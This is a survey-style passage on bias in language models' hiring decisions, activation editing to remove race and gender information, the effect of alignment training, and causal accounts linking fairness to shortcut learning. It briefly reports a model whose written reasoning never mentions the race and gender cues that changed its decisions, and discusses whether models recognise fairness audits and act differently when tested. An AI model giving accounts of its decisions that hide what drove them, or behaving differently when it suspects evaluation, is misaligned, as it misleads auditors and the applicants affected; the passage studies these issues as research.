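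### Anti-bias prompts under realistic conditions

The simplest remedy for bias in a model's decisions is to tell the model not to discriminate, and earlier studies had found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for simple prompts and then tested whether it held for more realistic ones.

Karvonen and Marks used 111 information technology résumés, changing the candidate's name and pronouns, and tried four anti-bias instructions. One explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. With these instructions and a simple prompt, the race gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in four open models. They then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page to the prompt. In some tests, they also told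 the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

The instructions no longer prevented bias. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. Gaps across the main tests reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also required a top candidate.

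Stricter standards may explain part of the increase. With simple prompts, the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so a slight preference could seldom change the outcome. With realistic details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, which left more candidates near the borderline. Even in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$ for an acceptance rate $p$, which adjust for this, Mistral's gap rose from about 0.18 to 0.46, so stricter standards do not explain all of the increase.

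Removing names would not solve the problem, because models also responded to less direct cues. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than others, and its decision changed with the candidate's group for 63 résumés. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. For example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable military computing skills, but rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was identical, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

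Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that neither adding a statement about fairness and diversity to the prompt nor asking for reasons consistently reduced gender differences in older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model, using a method called affine concept editing. For each attribute and each layer $l$, it has four steps:

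1. **Find the group means.** Run the model on synthetic texts about people from each of two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and average its internal vectors for each group. Call the averages $r_+^l$ and $r_-^l$.
2. **Compute a whitened direction.** Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma^l$, so that coordinates that vary widely for other reasons count for less. Then rescale the result to length one:

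$$\tilde{d}^l = \frac{r_+^l - r_-^l}{\sigma^l + \epsilon}, \qquad u^l = \frac{\tilde{d}^l}{\lVert \tilde{d}^l \rVert}$$

3. **Find the midpoint.** Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and take the value halfway between them:

$$b^l = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_+^l, u^l\rangle + \langle r_-^l, u^l\rangle\right)$$

4. **Shift every vector to the midpoint.** Whenever the model runs, replace each vector $v^l$ with

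$$v'^l = v^l - \left(\langle v^l, u^l\rangle - b^l\right)u^l$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ in step 2 prevents division by zero. Karvonen and Marks subtracted the corrections for race and gender together, at every layer and every position in the text.

Suppose that white candidates average 3 along the race direction and Black candidates average 1. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves vectors at 3.4 and 0.6 to 2. Steering, as in the mortgage study, would move both vectors by the same amount and preserve the difference between them. Setting the value to zero would also remove the difference, but zero may be far from the values the later layers normally receive. When Karvonen and Marks set it to zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. LEACE avoids a similar problem by keeping the overall average unchanged.

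The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the race direction came from synthetic texts that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models had treated the college as a sign of race and not only of prestige. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the average acceptance rate in the realistic hiring test:

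| Model | MMLU before and after | Acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this probably does not fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size would change the average by at most 6 points if both groups' final rates fell between the original two. The edit probably also made the model more lenient in general, which an employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to correct.

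### Why erasure worked better here

Erasure often did little for the fine-tuned biography classifiers. One reason the results differ is that the two kinds of test measure bias differently. A résumé audit compares two applications that are identical except for the signal of group membership, so an edit that makes their internal vectors the same must also make the decisions the same. A true-positive-rate gap compares different people, whose biographies also differ in content and wording. Removing gender from the vectors does not make those biographies equally easy to classify.

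The other explanations are conjecture, because Karvonen and Marks tested only prompted models. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it could not learn a substitute for the missing information, whereas refitting the classifier in the *LEACE* experiment restored much of the gap. Editing every layer may also matter, since a later layer could otherwise recover race or gender from the name. A classifier fine-tuned on unbalanced biographies also learns many links between gender and occupation, while a prompted model's preference for a group may depend on a simpler signal.

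Erasing racial information from a prompted model does not always remove its bias. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who tried this on two smaller models and reduced bias by only about half. The method also worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. A direct comparison would apply the same edit to a prompted model and a fine-tuned one, and measure bias in each using both matched pairs and true-positive-rate gaps.

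### How models represent competence

Race and gender could also affect a hiring decision indirectly, by changing how competent the model takes a candidate to be. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an effect in three small models. They averaged each model's vectors for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for statements by novices. The position of a text's vector $h$ along the resulting direction $e$ gives an expertise score:

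$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

To test whether this direction influences hiring, they added or subtracted the vector while the models judged the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used:

| Model | Hiring rate with vector subtracted | Normal rate | Rate with vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

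Fuentes and Mueller report that expertise scores differed between demographic groups although hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss bias in a model's representations. As in the mortgage study, however, steering does not show that the ordinary differences in scores between groups alter decisions.

It is also unclear what the expertise score measures, because rejected candidates in the Llama model often had higher scores than accepted ones, even though adding the vector increased hiring. The evidence for group differences is inconsistent too. In a separate test with professional questions, the paper's text describes differences by race and gender, but the caption of its main figure reports no significant ones.

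### The effect of alignment training

The preference for Black and female candidates is hard to explain if models simply copy the discrimination of human employers. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examines whether it comes from alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and human preferences.

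They tested 29 models, nine of them only pretrained, on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. Every résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. A regression then separated the effects of these attributes from those of qualifications:

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \beta \cdot (g_i - g_j) + \gamma \cdot (q_i - q_j) + c\,(s_i - s_j)$$

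Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model picks candidate $i$, and $g$, $q$ and $s$ are a candidate's group memberships, qualifications and position in the prompt. The regression estimates the weights $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $c$. In the aligned models, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women than for men and 8% higher for Black than for white candidates, but 6% lower for disabled candidates. When a woman and a man are equally qualified, 13% higher odds mean that the model picks the woman about 53% of the time.

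In the meta-analysis of field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer, but gave women 4% more. The models instead favored Black applicants, and they penalized disabled applicants less and favored women more than the employers did.

To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their own pretrained versions. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 396% and 413%, and the penalty for disability grew by 152%. But the weights on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%, because the pretrained models had almost ignored them. Dividing each group effect by the effect of a year's work experience puts the increases in proportion:

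| Candidate's group | Effect before alignment | Effect after alignment | Equivalent work experience before | Equivalent work experience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

By this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, and the penalty for disability shrank. Much of the amplification therefore seems to come from models choosing less randomly. The amplification still matters to applicants, because an aligned model's choices follow its preferences more consistently.

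The models in each pair share the same pretraining but make different decisions, so later training also affects how much a candidate's group matters. This suggests that not all such bias comes from web text. However, the pretrained models already leaned in the same directions. The direction of a preference may therefore come from pretraining, with alignment determining how strongly it affects a decision.

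When a résumé listed no work experience, the aligned models favored women less (0.096, down from 0.136) and penalized disability more (0.121, up from 0.072). In BBQ, stereotypes likewise influenced answers more when a question lacked evidence.

Wang and colleagues suggest that alignment data explains why disabled candidates fare worse than the other two groups. In the safety-related part of the data for Olmo-3, an open model, examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than examples advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than examples advocating racial equality. Wang and colleagues did not retrain a model with more examples about disability, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

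### Audits that point in different directions

Some recent audits find that models favour women or Black candidates, but VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment in which leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. Averaging the results for Black men and Black women could hide such a penalty, although Wang and colleagues looked for combined effects of race and gender and found no significant ones.

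The results also depend on what the models are asked. Gerszberg and colleagues found that the models were 14% more likely to hire women overall, but most recommended lower pay for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether the prompt described a regular recruiter or a senior expert.

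Part of this gap came from how the résumés described people. Keita and colleagues had called men "technical" or "decisive" and women "understanding" or "empathetic", to imitate common differences in how men and women are described. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. A model can therefore select women for interviews more often and still suggest lower pay for them, so an audit of interview decisions alone would miss the pay gap.

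The wording of the job advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Women received lower recommendation scores for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Candidates who were not white received lower scores when an advertisement asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style". The prompts stated the candidate's gender or race openly, so hidden cues alone cannot explain why the bias runs in the opposite direction. Some of the disagreement may be due to the small models and the different task, which was to rate how well a job suited a candidate.

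Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. Only names signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the estimated race gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded gaps larger than half a point.

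The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, so a high acceptance rate cannot explain the small gap. But the prompts were short and lacked the company details that had produced large gaps for Karvonen and Marks. The gap might also have been small because the models recognised a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of ranking identical applications, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they always ranked the candidates equally. They also ranked candidates equally when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

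To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank candidates of varying quality, balancing names across quality levels and list positions. The models' responses then identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and race still had no significant effect. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. An employer who uses a model to rank candidates would therefore need to vary the order in which they are listed, even if the model treats every group equally.

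## When unfairness and shortcut learning are the same problem

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 biographies, half are of nurses and half are of surgeons. Women make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons. Each biography contains a text cue, such as a mention of wards or operating theatres, that points to the right occupation 80% of the time for both women and men. A classifier receives the person's gender and the cue as inputs and predicts the occupation.

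The most accurate rule ignores the text. If a woman's text points to surgery, her gender favours nursing by 9 to 1 and her text favours surgery by 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 for nursing. The reverse holds for men. The best classifier therefore labels every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon, and it misses all 50 male nurses and all 50 female surgeons. Now suppose someone applies it to a population in which half of each occupation are women:

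| Rule | Accuracy, original population | Accuracy, balanced population | Female nurses recognised | Male nurses recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow gender | 90% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the text | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In this case, unfairness and shortcut learning are the same problem. Relying on gender causes both the gap between female and male nurses and the collapse in accuracy, and using the text instead removes both.

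Small changes to the example show that the two problems can occur separately. If the population never changes, the gender rule is still unfair, but it stays 90% accurate. If the cue is the design of the web page instead of gender, accuracy still falls to 50% when the designs change, but no social group is worse off unless the designs correlate with group membership. And if the vector for "nurse" lies close to "woman" but the classifier uses only the text, the model has a representational bias that causes neither problem.

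When unfairness and shortcut learning are the same problem, one method can reduce both. In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) sorted features by hand into causal and spurious ones, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews, or gender and race in law school admissions. They then penalised a model more heavily for giving weight to the spurious features. The penalty made the review classifier more accurate on reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment, and it made the admissions model treat women and men almost equally. But the method requires someone to decide beforehand which features are spurious, which cannot be determined from correlations in the data.

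### Counterfactual invariance

Causal reasoning helps with this decision. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. Two variables with no arrow between them can still be correlated, either because they share a common cause (confounding) or because of how people collected the data (selection). An example of selection is a website that mostly publishes profiles of female nurses and male surgeons.

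Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, used such graphs to define what it means for a model not to depend on something. Let $Z$ be the attribute that should not matter, here gender, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

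$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

The rule based on the text passes this test, unlike the rule based on gender. Swapping the pronouns in a biography only approximates the test, because other parts of the biography might also have changed if the person's gender were different.

Nobody can observe the same person's biography under both genders, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect. How this part is related to $Z$ in the data depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

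In the biographies, the label causes the text, which researchers call an anti-causal task. Surgeons, for example, write about surgery because they are surgeons. The text cue is correlated with gender, but only because both are correlated with occupation. Among surgeons, the cue is unrelated to gender. An invariant classifier therefore satisfies equalised odds, which compares women and men who have the same true label.

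In other tasks, the text causes the label. For instance, readers decide from a product review's text whether it was helpful. Suppose $Z$ is the review's sentiment, that people who review books are more cheerful, and that people who buy books give more "helpful" votes. A feature that sentiment does not affect, such as clear organisation, may be unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. But among reviews with many votes, a badly organised one is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be cheerful. An invariant classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity, but usually not equalised odds. If selection rather than confounding links sentiment to the votes, the matching criterion is equalised odds again, provided sentiment has no real influence on helpfulness.

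Choosing the wrong criterion can reduce accuracy. In the worked example, the text rule labels 74% of women and 26% of men as nurses, so it violates demographic parity even though it does not use gender. To equalise these shares, a classifier would have to use gender to offset the difference, for instance by relabelling about 65% of the women with nursing texts as surgeons. The best classifier that satisfies demographic parity would be right only about 57% of the time on the original population.

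Veitch and colleagues found a similar contrast in MultiNLI, where the label caused the text because crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. The researchers penalised BERT for making different predictions on pairs with and without negation. When the penalty compared only pairs with the same label, worst-group accuracy rose substantially and overall accuracy fell slightly. When it compared all pairs regardless of label, it did not improve on ordinary training. In another anti-causal task, predicting a product's category from its reviews, the penalty that ignored labels made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no penalty.

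It is not always clear whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that a writer may have the label in mind, or an annotator may infer it from the text. For the same comments and classifier, the matching fairness criterion is equalised odds if "toxic" describes what the writer intended, but may be demographic parity if it describes the judgement of readers.

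### A fairness condition that is nearly a robustness condition

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, made the link more precise for tasks in which the label causes the input. Their robustness condition is risk invariance, which requires a model's average loss to stay the same when the mix of groups within each label changes. If $R_{w,y}$ and $R_{m,y}$ are the average losses for women and men with label $y$, the loss on a new population $t$ is

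$$R_t = \sum_{y} P(y)\left[P_t(\text{woman} \mid y)\,R_{w,y} + P_t(\text{man} \mid y)\,R_{m,y}\right]$$

Under equalised odds, women and men have the same average loss for each label, so the mix of women and men makes no difference. This is why the text rule is 80% accurate on both populations. A risk-invariant classifier need not satisfy equalised odds, because groups can have equal average losses but different patterns of predictions, but Makar and D'Amour prove that the most accurate risk-invariant classifier does.

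They tested this on chest X-rays, where the label was pneumonia and the protected attribute was the patient's sex. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men. An ordinary network did best on data with the same imbalance, but its performance fell quickly as the imbalance weakened or reversed. Penalizing the network for violating demographic parity made it rely on sex in the opposite direction, much as in the worked example.

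The best results on the populations least like the training data came from a method designed for robustness. It gives each example the weight

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

where $v$ is the person's group, and then penalises differences between the groups in the weighted data. In the worked example, each male nurse would have a weight of 5 and each female nurse a weight of 0.56, so that gender no longer predicts occupation. This method also came closer to equalised odds than a penalty aimed directly at that criterion. The direct penalty has to split each small batch of training examples by label, which leaves too few for reliable estimates.

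Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extended the matching to a third criterion, calibration, which requires a given prediction to be equally likely to be correct for each group. They use the term counterfactual fairness for counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute, and show which criterion it is equivalent to in three situations:

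| Why the group predicts the label in the data | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The group affects how people record the label | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
| The group and the label affect who is in the data | Richer patients and ill patients are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| The group and the inputs affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for its own customers, who differ in race and finances | Calibration |

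In the second and third situations, they prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair classifier is also the most accurate classifier of any kind on a population without the selection. The second situation also requires the labels to be as common in that population as in the training data. Fairness then conflicts with accuracy only on the biased data. In a test with census records and a simulated protected attribute, when selection was based on the label, an ordinary model was 87.7% accurate on the biased data and 85.7% accurate on the unbiased data. The fair model scored 86.1% and 86.6%, which was as good on the unbiased data as a model trained on it.

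### Where the equivalence breaks down

The proof does not cover the first situation in the table, where the labels are biased, for example because annotators mistake dialect for abuse. Even a perfectly invariant classifier learns from the wrong labels. In the census test, the fair model reached 82.0% on correctly labelled data, better than the ordinary model's 80.3% but well below the 86.7% of a model trained on correct labels. The match with demographic parity also assumes that group membership affects only the recording of crimes and not how often people commit them, an assumption that is often disputed.

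The benefits for accuracy also require the population to change between training and testing. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They call removal effective if it takes out information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps to predict the label. An ideal ordinary model encodes group information only if it helps with prediction on the training data. If the test data have the same distribution, that information helps there too, so removing it must do some harm.

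In the worked example, ignoring gender lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on the original population and raises it by 30 on the balanced one. Removing every trace of gender from the vectors would lower accuracy on the original population by at least 33 points, because the text cue is itself evidence of gender and a classifier whose input contains no such evidence has to satisfy demographic parity.

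Another assumption is that the evidence for the label looks the same in every group. Makar and D'Amour give the counterexample of electrocardiograms, in which heart conditions look very different in children and adults. Biographies may fail this condition too, if female surgeons specialise in different operations from male ones. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested what such complications do to balancing, using images of handwritten digits with bands of coloured noise. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the colour was the spurious cue. They measured accuracy on data in which colour no longer predicted the digit:

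| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the digit | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, but with a second cue left unbalanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but colour depends on both the cue and the digit | 67.2% | 0% |

Balancing worked well only in the simplest case. It is also impossible if the data has no examples of some combination of group and label. For instance, the training data that Marks and colleagues used for SHIFT had no female professors or male nurses.

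Finally, the counterfactual may be unclear. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court has to assess. A white Bob might have had white parents but grown up in the same neighbourhood, or he might have had a different school, job and record of arrests. These versions of Bob would have different files, so a classifier could be invariant to one change and not to another. Résumé audits avoid the question by changing only the name, but they therefore test for a narrower kind of dependence. Makar and D'Amour avoid it by using risk invariance, which does not refer to counterfactual individuals.

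### What makes a cue spurious

All of these results assume that someone has already identified the attribute that should not matter. There are legal and ethical grounds for saying that gender should not matter in hiring, but researchers disagree about which words in a sentence a model should ignore.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a task meant to test the understanding of language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review by itself, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. In an ideal dataset with two labels, each word $x_i$ would therefore occur equally often with both:

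$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

They also explain why real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose a crowdworker considers random reviews and rejects each negative one containing "amazing" with probability $r$. Among the remaining reviews that contain "amazing", the positive share is then $1/(2-r)$, or two thirds if $r$ is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. In SNLI, they found statistically significant correlations even for common words such as "for" and "near".

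Eisenstein replies that such correlations are not all alike. In "the pizza was amazing", the word "amazing" might predict a positive label, and so might "pizza" if reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also more likely to fail in other data, since some reviewers may dislike pizza but few would use "amazing" as a criticism.

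Eisenstein shows that the statistical and causal definitions can disagree in both directions. "Pizza" predicts the label without affecting it. Conversely, suppose half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". No single word then predicts the label, but changing any of them reverses the sentiment. Words can therefore affect the label even when their counts are balanced. He concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, and that it is most useful to remove the label's correlations with features, like "pizza", that do not affect it.

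Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to classify the cases in between, such as negation. They use two probabilities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label $y$ would change if the feature $x_i$ were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce $y$:

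$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(\text{not } x_i) \neq y \mid x_i,\, y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(x_i) = y \mid \text{not } x_i,\, \text{not } y\big)$$

A feature is spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient to determine the label. "Spielberg" in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a model should ignore it. "Not" in a contradiction is usually necessary but not sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. Word overlap is the same kind of cue as "not".

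The two kinds of feature need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. Replacing "Spielberg" is a sound invariance test, but removing a "not" should usually change the model's answer. Challenge sets such as HANS keep the cue and change its context, which can introduce other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap in MultiNLI. Some failures on HANS may therefore be due to its unusual grammar rather than the shortcut.

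### Erasing a necessary feature

This distinction also predicts when erasure will damage a model. Joshi and colleagues added an irrelevant cue to MultiNLI by putting "!!" at the end of some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove either this cue or word overlap from RoBERTa's vectors. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Removing overlap took around 300 rounds and greatly reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, the group it is supposed to help.

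It also helps explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found that robust models encoded word overlap more strongly. If a model has to combine a cue with its context, a probe can recover the cue from the combination, just as anyone who knows that a phrase means "not good" knows that it contains a negation. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a probe could read each cue, using the same compression score:

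| Training | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subset of the data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

No method made overlap harder to decode. Only balancing made "!!" much harder to decode, and debiased focal loss had no effect, so the contrast between the two cues depends on the method. Experiments with artificial sequences give clearer support for the contrast. A symbol stayed easy to decode when the correct label depended on it in combination with others, even if it did not predict the label by itself. An irrelevant symbol became harder to decode as its correlation with the label weakened.

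Under these definitions, gender is irrelevant to some tasks and necessary for others. Changing the gender in a biography does not change the person's occupation. But in "Maria told John that she had won", a coreference system needs gender to work out who won. Identity words can be irrelevant in one sentence and necessary in another, even within the same task. Replacing "gay" in "I am a gay man" leaves the sentence harmless, while replacing "Muslims" with "Mondays" in "I hate all Muslims" turns abuse into a complaint. A toxicity detector that cannot recognise identity words would therefore miss some attacks on the groups it is supposed to protect.

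### No representation is fair for every task

If an attribute is harmful in one task and necessary in another, a developer cannot remove it once for all uses. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger limit in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. Their result concerns two different tasks on the same population, where the true label in at least one task is more common in one group than in the other. No representation can then allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds for both.

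The argument is that a representation good enough for one task can be misused for another. Suppose that 90% of men and 10% of women are surgeons, and that half of each group live in a city, regardless of occupation. If a representation allows perfect accuracy on occupation, someone can use it to build a perfect detector of surgeons. If they then present the detector's output as a prediction of who lives in a city, it will identify 90% of the men who do and 10% of the women, a true-positive-rate gap of 80 percentage points. The only way to prevent this is to remove the information about occupation from the representation, which makes it impossible to predict occupation.

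The guarantee in this theorem has to hold even against someone who wants to discriminate. An accurate classifier built for each task may have no such gap, and a perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds. The theorem therefore rules out only representations that make every system built on them fair, and individual systems can still be fair. Lechner and colleagues also prove that removing a given feature can make an accurate classifier more or less fair, depending on which other features remain. Using a protected attribute can help in practice too, as it did when the biography classifier Gate used gender to reduce its gaps.

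*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to large language models, which people use for tasks the developer never specified. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy, and someone writing an email about a dispute at work may need it to take into account how gender affected the dispute. Removing every attribute that could be sensitive in some task would leave too little information for most tasks. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop this argument mathematically, and they suggest that a model might eventually follow instructions to apply the fairness standard that suits each context. A developer can also edit a model for a single purpose, as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring, and keep the original for medical questions.
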